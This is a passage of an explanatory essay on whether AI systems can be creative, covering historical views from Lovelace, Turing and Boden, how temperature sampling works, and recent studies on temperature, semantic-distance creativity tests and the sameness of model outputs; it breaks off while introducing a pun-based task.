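# Can AI systems improvise or be creative? Noise, sensitivity to small changes, and novel output

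## What do "creative" and "improvise" mean, and where does chance enter a machine?

Generative AI systems learn from large collections of text, pictures or music and then produce new material of the same kind. Most of them use random numbers to do this, so the same request can produce a different poem or picture each time. Some people call this variety creativity, or compare it to a jazz player's improvising. Others see it as chance applied to other people's work, and think any creativity comes from whoever picks out the good results.

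Artists used chance long before they had computers. Dorin (2013), in *Chance and Complexity*, describes eighteenth-century musical games in which dice decided which phrase came next, and the composer John Cage's use of the I Ching, an ancient Chinese divination text, to give up control over the details of a piece. The suggestion that chance might make a machine creative goes back to the founding document of artificial intelligence, *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, which listed "Randomness and Creativity" as the last of its seven topics. McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) offered a conjecture they called "fairly attractive and yet clearly incomplete", that creative thinking differs from unimaginative but competent thinking by the addition of some randomness. They added that intuition has to guide the randomness or it will be inefficient.

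The full proposal by McCarthy and colleagues includes a more detailed plan by one of the four, Nathaniel Rochester, an IBM engineer who had worked on originality in machines on and off for about five years. His plan starts from a problem that everyone who tried has failed to solve. All the methods that a culture hands down fail on such a problem, so the solver has to do something that looks unreasonable by the standards of those methods. Acting at random would produce many unreasonable acts, but so few possible acts are useful that the search would take far too long. Rochester thought that fairly new problems need a little randomness, and that problems that have gone unsolved for a long time need "a really bizarre deviation from traditional methods".

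Rochester himself raised the objection that a machine could try the possibilities in order, starting with the most likely, instead of choosing at random. He answered that scientists who guess at random can share a problem without duplicating each other's work or conferring endlessly, and that game theory favours some unpredictability in anyone who competes with others. For a machine, randomness might overcome "the shortsightedness and prejudices of the programmer". He conceded that none of this proves randomness necessary. He also noted that if a program generated a random number once in every 10,000 steps and executed it as an instruction, the likely result would be chaos, followed by a halt. By contrast, when people are half asleep or slightly drunk, their slips of speech almost make sense. Rochester suggested that the brain may be built so that a slight error in reasoning introduces randomness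 in just the right place.

### Can a machine originate anything?

The best-known objection to machine creativity is a century older than the proposal. Charles Babbage, a Cambridge mathematician, planned but never completed the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that would have taken its instructions from punched cards. In 1843 Ada Lovelace published a translation of an article about the engine, along with her own *Notes by the Translator*. She wrote that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and can do "whatever we know how to order it to perform".

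Lovelace allowed the engine more than people who quote that line often mention. She thought that if someone could express the relations between musical sounds as operations, the engine "might compose elaborate and scientific pieces of music of any degree of ...". She also imagined making up arbitrary laws for a mathematical series and setting the engine to work on them, to reach results that nobody would otherwise have thought of obtaining, though she rated this as little more than "philosophical amusement". Her objection is that the engine carries out orders that people supply, not that its output would be dull or familiar.

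The British mathematician Alan Turing gave several replies to Lovelace, some stronger than others. One starts from the fact that the Analytical Engine was a universal machine, which means that with enough storage and speed it could mimic any other digital computer. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) argued that if any digital computer can originate something, then the engine could have done so too, and Lovelace had no evidence for it. That is correct, but it leaves open whether any digital computer can originate something.

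Turing also considered the claim that a machine can never do anything really new. He asked who can be certain that their own original work did not grow from a seed planted by a teacher. This shows at most that people, too, may never do anything really new. He preferred to answer a different version of the claim, that a machine can never take us by surprise. Machines surprised him "with great frequency", partly because he calculated in a hurry, and partly because nobody sees all the consequences of a fact as soon as they learn it. A critic might say that the surprise comes from a creative act in Turing's own mind and does the machine no credit. He replied that being surprised by a person or a book requires just as much of a creative act. The reply is fair against anyone who treats surprise as the mark of human originality, but it does not show that surprising output is original, since accidents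 such as a burst pipe are surprising too.

Turing's paper first mentions randomness as a curiosity. Some computers had instructions that amounted to throwing a die and storing the result. People sometimes said such machines had free will, though Turing would not use that phrase himself. He pointed out that an observer cannot normally tell whether a machine has a random element, because a machine whose choices follow the digits of π looks much the same.

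Later in the paper, Turing says that a machine that learns should probably include a random element, because learning is a search for behaviour that will satisfy the teacher. He illustrates this with a puzzle: find a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. One can start at 51 and count up, or pick numbers at random until one fits. Counting is the faster method for this puzzle. The only answer is 81, which counting reaches on the thirty-first try, while random picks with repeats allowed take 149 tries on average. The case for chance depends on two conditions that the puzzle does not meet: a great many behaviours would satisfy the teacher, and an orderly search might have to go through an enormous number of failures before it reached any of them. Like the Dartmouth group, Turing was wary of too much randomness. He thought that intelligent behaviour departs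 only slightly from the complete discipline of computation.

### What counts as creative

Psychologists mostly define a creative product as one that is new and has value, for example by being useful, effective or well suited to its task. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023) calls this "the standard definition" in psychology, citing a 2012 overview by Runco and Jaeger. The value condition excludes what Kant called "original nonsense". A long string of random letters has probably never existed before, but nobody would call it creative. For machines that draw random numbers, creativity depends mostly on the value condition, since they can produce that sort of novelty without limit.

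Some philosophers doubt that condition. Because an instrument of torture can be ingenious, Paisley Livingston requires only that a creative product be effective for its intended end, good or bad, and Berys Gaut requires that it be good of its kind. Alison Hills and Alexander Bird do not accept even that. They hold that an elaborate torture device that kills its victims too quickly, and so fails as torture, may still be creative if it is new and came about in the right way. If they are right, nobody can tell whether a thing, including a machine's output, is creative just by inspecting it. Theorists disagree about what the right way is. Maria Kronfeldner requires that the maker did not copy the idea and did not fully foresee it. Several others require that an agent made it, which rules out a beautiful and unique snowflake.

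Margaret Boden, a British philosopher and cognitive scientist, has had the most influence on people who study creativity in computers. In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, Boden (2004) adds surprise to the usual two conditions, so a creative idea or object has to be "new, surprising, and valuable". Creativity comes in degrees, and she would rather ask how creative an idea is, and in which ways, than whether it is creative at all.

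Boden also asks to whom the idea is new. Suppose a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* compares sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. Shakespeare had the idea first, but she did not get it from him. Boden calls such an idea psychologically creative, or P-creative, because it is new to the person who has it. An idea is historically creative, or H-creative, if, as far as anyone knows, nobody has had it before. Boden needs only the psychological sense to explain how minds come up with ideas.

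The distinction is awkward to apply to a language model. A sentence may differ from everything in the training data (the text the model learned from), only from the model's other outputs, or from everything anyone has ever written. The first kind of novelty comes closest to Boden's psychological sense, but outsiders can rarely check for it because companies rarely publish the data.

Boden divides creativity into three kinds, according to how the surprise comes about. Combinational creativity puts familiar ideas together in an unfamiliar way, as when a physicist compares an atom to the solar system. She says that a computer can do this "till Kingdom come", but that random combinations are worth keeping only if some intelligible path connects the ideas. Finding such paths takes a lot of knowledge. JAPE, a program that makes children's puns (a depressed train is a "low-comotive"), needs templates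 for each type of joke and a network of more than 30,000 linked items covering meaning, spelling and sound.

Exploratory creativity finds new possibilities within the existing rules of what Boden calls a conceptual space, a structured style of thought such as chess, the sonnet or tonal harmony. AARON, Harold Cohen's drawing program, is an example, and galleries have exhibited its drawings. Transformational creativity changes the rules themselves. Schoenberg arrived at atonal music by dropping the requirement of a home key. The chemist Kekulé found the ring structure of benzene by giving up the assumption that a molecule must be an open string. Boden (1994), in *Précis of The creative mind*, calls mere combination "improbabilist" and reserves "impossibilist" for ideas that the old space could not have generated.

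Chance can operate at either depth. In the lecture *Creativity*, Boden (1994) compares two programs that breed coloured images by random mutation while a person picks the survivors. In Stephen Todd and William Latham's program, mutations can alter only superficial parts of the code, such as numbers, and the pictures clearly resemble one another. In Karl Sims's program, mutations can splice and nest whole pieces of code, and a new picture may look nothing like its parent. Even Sims could not explain exactly how a given picture had come from the one before. Boden does not rank Sims's program higher. Latham, a trained sculptor, wanted to explore one style thoroughly, and sudden departures from it would have got in his way.

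Alan Bundy questioned the sharp line between exploring and transforming in a comment on the National Humanities Center's *Can computer models help us to understand human creativity?* (2010), using rugby as his example. Players look for new tactics within the rules. The sport's governing board changes the rules, but it is also searching a space, that of possible rules for a safe and watchable game. A rule change that transforms the players' space is therefore part of the board's exploration of its own, higher-level space. Bundy concluded that with machines, a human programmer has usually built the higher-level space and so has already done the hard part. This is Lovelace's objection applied to the higher-level space.

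Improvisation is different from creativity, because a person can create something slowly at a desk and can also improvise something stale. To improvise is to decide what to do while doing it, in response to circumstances that nobody settled beforehand. A pianist improvises when answering a phrase the drummer has just played, but not when repeating a solo worked out last week, even if the audience cannot tell the difference. This definition does not require chance or a good result.

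### Randomness relative to what?

People often treat unpredictability as the essence of creativity, which would mean that a machine following fixed rules cannot be creative. Boden examines this idea in *Chance, Chaos, Randomness, Unpredictability*, a chapter of her book *The Creative Mind* (2004), by distinguishing absolute from relative randomness. Absolute randomness is the absence of any order or cause, and quantum physics is its usual example. Relative randomness is the absence of any order relevant to a particular body of knowledge or interest. Unpredictability divides the same way, into what nobody could foresee even in principle and what certain people cannot foresee in practice. The fall of a die is random relative to the gamblers, but may not be to an engineer who has filmed the throw at high speed. *Classical, quantum and biological randomness as relative unpredictability* (Calude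 and Longo, 2015) generalizes this by defining randomness as unpredictability with respect to a theory and a measurement.

On Boden's account, human creativity needs only relative unpredictability. Nobody can list everything Coleridge had read and half remembered, or work through all the associations even with such a list, so nobody could predict his poems. She then supposes that a psychologist does predict a composer's next symphony. The music would be no less beautiful, and the composer would still have explored a musical space and found something new to them. The psychologist could claim only to have come up with it first. On this view, a process can be fully determined and still be creative.

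Boden adds a special case, which she calls butterfly-unpredictability. Some systems obey fixed equations but are so sensitive to small differences that one more decimal place in the measurements can completely change the outcome. In 1961 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz wanted to repeat part of a computer weather simulation, and typed in 0.506 from a printout where the machine had stored 0.506127. The new run soon looked nothing like the old one. Boden doubts that this sensitivity explains creativity, because an unpredictable idea is useful only against a background of stable principles, such as tonal harmony for a composer or the rules of valency for a chemist.

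Boden's larger claim, as she puts it in the 1994 lecture, is that "constraints make creativity possible". Her best illustration is a pair of jazz programs. One, by Paul Hodgson, takes a melody, a harmony and a rhythm and makes random choices on many dimensions, such as playing a fragment of a scale of random length, swapping one note for another, or coming in slightly ahead of the beat. But the scale always fits the chord at that point, and the replacement note comes from the same scale. Professional musicians quite often heard ideas in its playing that they might want to develop. The second program, by the psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird, composes a chord sequence in advance and then improvises over it. Its improvising rules refer back no further than the previous note or chord, because a player with limited memory and no time would have to work that way. It reached the level of a moderately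 competent beginner. Both programs get their variety from choices that the rules have already made musically safe, which resembles Rochester's drunken slip of the tongue far more than his random instruction. Boden's claim doesn't settle how tight the constraints should be, and Schoenberg made progress by dropping one.

### How a language model picks a word

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step the model takes all the text so far and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, which typically runs to tens of thousands of entries or more. Chance plays no part up to this point. A separate procedure turns the scores into probabilities and makes the choice. The standard formula for the first half of that job is the softmax:

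$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, $p_i$ is its probability, and $e$ is about 2.718. The exponential makes every term positive, and dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to one. The user or developer chooses $T$, the temperature.

Suppose the text so far is "The moon rose over the" and only three tokens can come next: "sea" with a score of 2, "hills" with 1 and "laundry" with 0. The program draws a random number between 0 and 1, lays the three tokens' probabilities end to end along that interval, and picks the token whose stretch contains the number. The last column of the table shows which token it picks when the number is 0.85.

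| Temperature | sea | hills | laundry | Choice at 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 | sea |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 | hills |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 | laundry |

(Rounding makes two of the rows add up to slightly more than one.)

The same scores and the same random number give three different words. Temperature changes the gaps between the tokens' probabilities but not their order. When two scores differ by one point, the higher-scoring token is $e^{1/T}$ times as likely as the lower, which is about 7.4 times at temperature 0.5, 2.7 times at temperature 1 and 1.6 times at temperature 2. As the temperature rises, the three probabilities all approach one third. As it falls toward zero, the probability of "sea" approaches 1. The formula would divide by zero at temperature zero, so programs take the highest-scoring token every time at that setting. Engineers call this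 greedy choice, and it needs no random number. Random sampling means choosing a token by chance according to the probabilities.

Many systems also trim the list of tokens before drawing from it. Top-p truncation keeps the most likely tokens, in order, until their probabilities add up to at least a chosen threshold $p$, then discards the rest and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. With a threshold of 0.9 at temperature 1, "sea" and "hills" together reach 0.91, so "laundry" drops out and the other two rise to 0.73 and 0.27. At temperature 2, the same pair falls short of 0.9, so "laundry" stays. The number of tokens kept therefore varies from step to step, from very few when the model puts nearly all the probability on one continuation to many when it spreads the probability widely.

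The random number in this procedure is noise in the strict sense, variation that carries no information about the task. The value 0.85, for example, is unrelated to moons. Everything that makes "hills" a better continuation than "laundry" is in the scores, which come from training and from the text so far. In the Dartmouth proposal's terms, the scores guide the randomness that the draw supplies.

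The chance of departing from the likeliest token at least once grows with each step. If ten steps in a row had the odds in the table, the chance of getting the likeliest token every time would be about 24 percent at temperature 0.5 and under 2 percent at temperature 1. Each chosen token also becomes part of the input for the next step. After "laundry", the model may well give high scores to "line" and "sheets", and a poem about the sea can turn into a poem about washing. The noise affects only the choice of each token, and the model then computes a sensible continuation of whatever was chosen.

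Boden's distinction between the improbable and the impossible seems to fit this formula poorly. The softmax never gives any token a probability of zero, so without truncation every possible text has some chance of appearing. No string of words is impossible for the model in the way that atonal music was impossible under the rules of tonal harmony. If a language model has conceptual spaces at all, they must lie in the pattern of its scores, which tokens score highly after which text. Raising the temperature at a given step leaves the scores unchanged but makes the model choose unlikely tokens more often.

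### Seeds and repeatable chance

A computer typically gets its random numbers from a pseudo-random generator, a fixed rule that starts from a number called the seed and turns each number into the next, so they are not random in any absolute sense. A toy version multiplies by 5, adds 3 and keeps the remainder after division by 16. Starting from 7, it gives 6, 1, 8, 11, 10, 5 and so on, returning to 7 after sixteen steps and then repeating. Dividing each number by 16 gives values between 0 and 1 that can be used for sampling, the first four being 0.375, 0.0625, 0.5 and 0.6875. Four separate draws with those values, at the odds for temperature 1, would produce "sea" three times and then "hills". Practical generators work the same way with far larger numbers, and their sequences take longer than a human lifetime to repeat.

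A program that takes its seed from a changing source produces a different result on each run. *What is Generative Art?*, an artist's introduction to the field, says the computer's clock is a common choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chance versus Randomness* distinguishes between the two terms, and the distinction applies here because the process involves no chance, yet the sequence looks random. Turing had already written a small program of this kind on the Manchester computer. It answered any sixteen-figure number with another number within two seconds, and he defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict a new one. Its output was unpredictable to anyone who had not seen the program.

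Some computers collect physical noise, such as noise from electrical circuits. If engineers used it in a language model instead of a seeded random number generator, nobody could repeat a run by entering a seed. The text would be neither better nor worse, because the sampling procedure receives only a number, whatever its source. So it is hard to see how a machine's creativity could depend on whether its randomness is genuine.

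If the seed is fixed, the same model with the same prompt and settings will normally return exactly the same text, because the scores come from arithmetic and the draws follow a rule. The text can still vary because computers round the result of each calculation. A long sum can therefore come out slightly differently when the hardware adds its terms in another order, and the processors that run large models may change the order with the workload. Such a small difference hardly ever matters. But if the random number falls right at the border between two tokens, the difference can change which one is chosen, and the two texts then diverge, much as Lorenz's two weather runs did. The same can happen with greedy choice when two scores are nearly tied.

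The common type of image generator, called a diffusion model, uses noise on a larger scale. It starts from a field of random values and removes the noise step by step until a picture is left. The seed fixes the starting field, so changing the seed usually changes the picture even when the request stays the same.

### Three questions that get mixed up

Suppose that a model at a high temperature draws the word "laundry" and writes a fine poem about washing lines in moonlight, which the person who asked for it keeps. An experimenter can test whether the noise caused the novelty by changing only the seed or the temperature and checking whether the greedy version is any less new. Whether the poem counts as creative depends on the definition. Under the standard definition, a new and valuable poem qualifies no matter how it arose. Hills and Bird would want to know about the process that produced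 it, so measuring its novelty would not settle the question for them.

Whether a poem is creative and who deserves credit for it are separate questions. Someone who grants that the poem is creative still has to say whether the credit belongs to the machine, its makers, the writers whose work it learned from, or the person who threw away nineteen other drafts. People in this dispute often prove one point and claim to have proved another. Showing that random numbers produced the variety doesn't settle whether the machine deserves credit, and neither does showing that the poem is good. Lovelace kept these questions separate in 1843. The engine she described might have composed elaborate music with no random element, but by her account it would not have originated any of it.

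## Does more random sampling make a language model more creative?

People often call temperature the creativity setting of a language model. This is partly true in the trivial sense that some randomness is needed to get different stories, since greedy decoding gives nearly the same one every time. It is less obvious that adding more randomness makes the stories more novel or better.

Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2024), in *Is Temperature the Creativity Parameter of Large Language Models?*, tested this by giving Llama 2-Chat 70B the prompt "Write a story." They varied only the temperature, across seven values between 0.001 and 2. The reference was a story generated by greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token. Thirty-six people, most of whom had little experience of writing or reviewing stories, rated 31 other stories on five-point scales. They judged how novel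 and how typical each story was compared with the reference, how well its sentences fit together, and how hard it was to follow.

Raising the temperature by 1 raised the novelty rating by 0.31 points, or about 0.6 points over the whole range from 0 to 2. It also made stories harder to follow by 0.24 points. Typicality and the fit between sentences did not change reliably. Peeperkorn and colleagues call the link between temperature and novelty weak and the link with incoherence moderate. Readers did not agree well about which stories were novel, and the study tested only one model with one request, which is limited evidence for a general conclusion.

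They also generated 100 stories at each temperature and measured how far each was from the one produced by greedy decoding. High-temperature stories were not much farther away than low-temperature ones. A high temperature mainly made unusual stories appear sooner in a small batch.

At every step, even at temperature 2, the program could draw only from the 50 most likely tokens. This limit probably made all these results less pronounced.

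### Where the text falls apart

Some arithmetic shows why that cap matters. Suppose one sensible token scores 15 points above each of 100,000 tokens that make no sense in the sentence. At temperature 0.8, the senseless tokens together get 0.07 percent of the probability. At temperature 1 they get about 3 percent, and at 1.5 about 82 percent. Each senseless token is still unlikely, but there are so many that modestly flattening the distribution makes it likely that one of them will be chosen.

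Parupudi, Ponnada and colleagues (2026), in *Before and After Temperature*, recorded something close to this in a real model, the small Llama 3.1 8B. They gave it 500 creative requests, such as story openings and unusual uses for everyday objects, at temperatures of 0.3, 0.8 and 1.5, and saved the scores behind every token. At 0.8, the program drew a token from outside the 100 most likely in 0.09 percent of positions. At 1.5, it drew from outside the 200 most likely in 88.4 percent of positions. The researchers report that the share of probability on tokens that were plausible before temperature was applied fell from 98 percent at 0.8 to 87 percent at 1.5, but that calculation covers only the 200 most likely tokens, so the real drop must be far larger.

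Two language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, then ranked the three responses to each request by creativity. GPT-4o put the response from temperature 1.5 last for 499 of the 500 requests, and Gemini put it last for all of them. Three human raters did the same for essentially every item in a subset of 150. This agreement is weaker evidence because the instructions told judges to penalise incoherence and the human raters were co-authors of the paper. Still, text made up mostly of very improbable words would rank poorly under any instructions.

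Parupudi and colleagues found that the best predictor of these rankings was the number of tokens needed to cover 90 percent of the probability at each position, counted before temperature is applied. Even at the positions where the model was most certain, that number was at least ten times larger in the runs at temperature 1.5 than in the cooler runs, where it averaged 1. Temperature cannot change this number directly, so the difference must come from the text the model has already generated. Once a few senseless words are in the input, no continuation is clearly the most likely, so the model's probabilities are already flatter before temperature flattens them further.

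Below that point, the temperature made little difference to the rankings. GPT-4o ranked the output at 0.8 first for 293 requests and the output at 0.3 first for 217, counting ties for both. Gemini's rankings were similar, and the human raters ranked the two almost equally.

What a higher temperature does deliver is variety. Tan, Choy and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks*, drew ten candidate continuations at each step of a task, grouped those with the same meaning, and computed the entropy of the groups:

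$$H = -\sum_i P(C_i)\log P(C_i)$$

Here $P(C_i)$ is the share of probability that falls on group $i$. The entropy is zero if every candidate expresses the same idea, and about 1.39 if the probability is spread evenly over four ideas. It rose with temperature across the models tested. It also matched people's judgements better than word-overlap measures did when they compared which model had the wider range of ideas. This is decent evidence that more random sampling gives a person a wider range of ideas to pick from, at least until the text breaks down, but the entropy doesn't measure whether the extra ideas are any good.

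### A test that random words can win

Many researchers have looked for a number that would measure creativity itself, and the Divergent Association Task has been a favourite. Jay Olson and colleagues introduced it for people in 2021. A person names ten nouns that are as different from each other as possible, and a program scores the first seven valid ones. It looks up a vector for each noun, a list of numbers computed from large amounts of text so that words with related meanings point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 when they point the same way and close to 0 when the words are unrelated. The distance between two nouns is then

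$$\text{Nov}(w_i,w_j) = 100\,\bigl(1-\cos(\mathbf{e}_{w_i},\mathbf{e}_{w_j})\bigr)$$

where $\mathbf{e}_w$ is the vector of the noun $w$. The final score is the average over all 21 pairs, and usually lies between 60 and 110.

Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues gave the task to people and models in *Divergent Creativity in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026). *Beyond Divergent Creativity* (Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle, 2026) reports that GPT-4 and the small Llama 3.1 8B outscored people in that study. Peeperkorn and colleagues cite an earlier study by Honghua Chen and Nai Ding, who found a limited gain at higher temperatures. But Chen and Ding also scored nouns drawn at random from WordNet, a large electronic dictionary, and these generally scored higher than any of their models.

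Nakajima and colleagues repeated the comparison with fifteen models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. They collected 500 responses per model at temperatures of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5. The exceptions were the Claude models, which have a maximum temperature of 1.0, and the Llama 3.1 models, which did not return usable lists at 1.5. They also drew 500 lists of random nouns from WordNet. They replaced the test's usual word vectors with a newer kind because the old ones tend to exaggerate the distance of rare words.

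Temperature had no consistent effect on scores, which rose with it in some model families and fell in others. No family beat the random nouns at any temperature. Most families also scored higher when the prompt included the test's name and an instruction to maximise the score, so familiarity with the test also affects scores.

The comparison was not quite even, because the prompt told the models to avoid specialised vocabulary, while the random draw from the dictionary could include obscure botanical and chemical terms. But this does little to defend the test, since the scoring doesn't account for the difference.

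Random words score very well because the test measures only how far apart the words are, not whether they have value. They still aren't creative under the standard definition, because the ten nouns have no value for anything. The test may still work for people. A machine can get the same score by drawing words at random, but people can't draw evenly from their vocabulary. A person who names distant words has probably searched widely through memory, and that ability may help with other creative work.

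Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues (2026), in *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?*, built a program that starts with a random noun and keeps adding whichever noun is least similar, on average, to those already on the list. Its average score is 94.1, compared with 81.1 for 55 language models and 78.4 for people, although the human scores were calculated with only one of the three sets of word vectors used for the others.

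### Adding a cue word

Nakajima and colleagues tried to repair the test by adding a requirement of relevance. In their Conditional Divergent Association Task, the model gets a cue word and has to name ten nouns that differ as much as possible from each other while all relating to the cue. For "unity", Gemini 2.0 Flash gave a list that included "harmony", "separation" and "coalition". There were 539 cues, all common English nouns. Novelty uses the same formula as before, and the appropriateness of a noun $w$ to a cue $c$ is

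$$\text{App}(c,w) = 100\,\bigl(1+\cos(\mathbf{e}_c,\mathbf{e}_w)\bigr)$$

averaged over the first seven valid nouns.

Appropriateness and novelty trade off against each other. A list of synonyms for the cue scores poorly on novelty, and a random list scores poorly on appropriateness. Suppose that every noun has cosine $a$ with the cue and that the nouns have nothing else in common. Any two of them then have cosine $a^2$ with each other. Raising $a$ from 0.3 to 0.6 increases appropriateness from 130 to 160 and reduces novelty from 91 to 64.

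A model gets a score only if its lists are more appropriate than random nouns by a margin that chance would very rarely produce. The score is then the average novelty. This threshold excludes words picked at random, but it is low, and every model passed it at every temperature, so the ranking depends on novelty alone. Smaller models generally ranked higher, and larger ones stayed closer to the cue.

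Raising the temperature noticeably increased novelty in several small models, such as GPT-4o mini, but barely changed it in Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Scout. At temperature 1.5, 68 of GPT-4's 539 lists were invalid. Nakajima and colleagues suspect that training large models to be helpful and safe also narrows their output, so raising the temperature adds little novelty. They note that a correlation across models cannot establish this.

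### High scores from the same few words

If these tests measure creativity, they should predict which models do well at creative work. Schapiro and colleagues compared the test scores with several benchmarks, including three rankings of creative writing and two measures of how much a model's answers vary when someone repeats the same open-ended request. The table gives the correlations, where 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means none.

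| What the test should predict | Original task | Task with a cue word |
|---|---|---|
| Creative writing, user votes (Arena) | 0.49 | 0.00 |
| Creative writing, AI judge (EQ-Bench) | 0.76 | 0.04 |
| Creative writing, AI judges (Mazur) | 0.61 | 0.29 |
| Variety of repeated answers (Hivemind) | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Variety of repeated answers (NoveltyBench) | 0.06 | 0.25 |

Only the original task's three correlations with creative writing are statistically significant. They remain significant after Schapiro and colleagues control for scores on a general test of knowledge and reasoning. This is a reasonable control because stronger models tend to do better on nearly everything, including writing stories.

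So only the faulty test predicts good writing. A likely reason is that once every model has passed the repaired test's threshold for appropriateness to the cue, only novelty affects the score. Appropriateness correlates at 0.50 and 0.42 with the first two writing rankings, while novelty given the cue correlates with neither.

Random words can win the test, but the correlation still holds among language models, which all produce their lists in roughly the same way. A program that picked words at random from a dictionary would top the test without being able to write a story. A high score is therefore some evidence about a language model, but no evidence about an arbitrary generator of words. For the same reason, raising a model's score by making its output more random gives no grounds to expect better stories.

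A model can score highly and still repeat many of the same words from list to list. GPT-5.4 had the highest score of the 55 models, but it included "quasar" in 39 of its 40 lists at temperature 1 and in all 40 at temperature 2. Each set of 40 lists contained 400 words, of which only 98 were distinct at temperature 1 and 99 at temperature 2. Claude Sonnet 4.6 put "justice" in every list at every temperature.

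The newer models' tidy lists at temperature 2, with no trimming of unlikely tokens, are hard to reconcile with the collapse of Llama 3.1 8B at 1.5. Either the newer models' probabilities are far more sharply peaked, or the companies' systems limit sampling in ways that outside researchers can't see. In both cases, users will gain little by raising the temperature.

Training seems to matter much more than random sampling. Schapiro and colleagues ran two versions of each of five models at temperature 1, one trained only to continue text and the other trained further to follow instructions. The further training raised the average test score from 77.4 to 81.4 but cut the number of different words across 40 lists from 296 to 97. In the most extreme case, a small Llama model used just 13 different words to fill 400 places, with "basket" in every list.

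### The Artificial Hivemind

The same repetition appears in answers to ordinary requests, and between models from different companies. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) took 100 open-ended requests of the kind people send to chatbots and collected 50 answers to each from each of 25 models, at temperature 1. They then converted the answers to vectors to measure how similar they were. In 79 percent of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers to one request was above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. When the request was for a metaphor about time, the answers formed two clusters on a two-dimensional plot, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

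Jiang and colleagues also tried min-p sampling, which is designed to give more variety. It keeps every token whose probability is at least a set fraction of the most likely token's. With a fraction of 0.1, the cutoff is 6.7 percent when the most likely token has a probability of 67 percent, and 8.7 percent when it has 87 percent. This is meant to allow a high temperature where many words would fit, while excluding unlikely tokens that would make no sense. With min-p at temperature 2, near-identical answers became rarer, but 61.2 percent of pairs still had a similarity above 0.8. They took this as a reason to look for remedies in training as well as in sampling.

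Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, dispute most of this. They object mainly to judging a similarity of 0.8 against pairs of answers to unrelated requests, which score about 0.11. Two answers to the same request share a topic, a format and much of their vocabulary, whoever wrote them. A fairer comparison is with pairs that answer the same request with different ideas, such as a river metaphor and a thief metaphor. These pairs typically have a similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20 and 32 percent of them exceed 0.8. By that standard, much of the measured sameness comes from answering the same question. But the pairs that Jiang and colleagues measured exceed 0.8 two to three times as often, so the shared question doesn't explain all of it.

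The second complaint concerns the two clusters. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 new metaphors about time from 15 more recent models and had a language model label what each answer compared time to. "River" appeared in 80.5 percent of answers and "weaver" in 13.6 percent, less often than "sculptor" and "pickpocket". (The shares add up to more than 100 percent because some answers offered several metaphors.) They also labelled 2,150 answers from the original project, where "river" appeared in 90.2 percent and weaving in 3.3 percent. The description of two clusters was wrong, but the actual pattern of one dominant metaphor and many rare ones makes the answers look more alike, if anything.

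The measured variety of metaphors depends on which answers are counted. Raising $e$ to the power of the entropy gives an effective number of metaphors, which is 4 if four are equally common. This number is 6.23 across all 750 answers, but much of that comes from a few models that replied with several options. Among the 617 answers that gave a single metaphor, it is 1.86.

Time was also a convenient example because it was among the least varied of the twelve topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried, which included love, food and the internet.

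Their third complaint is that min-p may not increase variety at all, in which case its failure here isn't evidence about other ways of sampling. Some of the same researchers had earlier reanalysed the human ratings that min-p's inventors released. They report that the inventors left out a third of the scores they had collected, and that the full data show no advantage over ordinary sampling in quality, diversity, or the balance between them. This is the critics' side of the dispute. But whether or not they are right about min-p, the inference they attack fails, because one unsuccessful sampling method can't show that all of them will be unsuccessful.

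The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Schaeffer and colleagues quote Jiang and colleagues as saying that responses "form just two primary clusters" and that solutions "are needed at the model training level". In another version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues use milder wording. They describe two "visually prominent regions", say that unrelated pairs are not a matched baseline, and present training as one part of a broader approach. Schaeffer and colleagues also computed an average similarity of 0.805 among one model's answers in their own data, in line with the original finding.

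Nobody has measured how varied people's answers would be. Comparing time to a river is at least as old as Heraclitus, and a crowd of human writers might well favour it too. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot to find out, but set it aside because they suspected that most of the submissions came from language models. The evidence therefore shows that models repeat themselves and each other heavily at normal temperatures, but not that they do so more than the people whose writing they might replace.

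Rewording the request changed the answers more than min-p had. Schaeffer and colleagues kept the temperature at 1 and reworded the request, for instance by telling the models that they were a poet known for startling imagery. Under the most effective rewordings, the most common idea's share of the classifiable answers fell from 48 percent to about 35 percent, and the vectors spread out in many more directions. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.34 to about 4, which could be chance, and nobody checked whether the new metaphors were better than the river metaphor.

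## Does it matter where the noise is put in?

Temperature acts only after the model has computed its scores. Noise can also enter earlier, through the text the model reads, the numbers inside the network, or the choice of what to write about. The effect of rewording the request for metaphors about time was a hint that adding noise earlier might work better.

In *Roll the dice & look before you leap*, Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested this with small artificial tasks they invented, in which a program can check every output. Real writing would be a poor test, because nobody can check a poem against everything a model has read.

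### A pun as a network of links

Nagarajan and colleagues model their main task on a children's joke: "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers." Spies and shoes have little to do with each other, but both are linked to "sneakers". The writer has to choose the punchline before writing the question, even though the punchline comes last. Nagarajan and colleagues treat this as a rudimentary case of Boden's combinational creativity.

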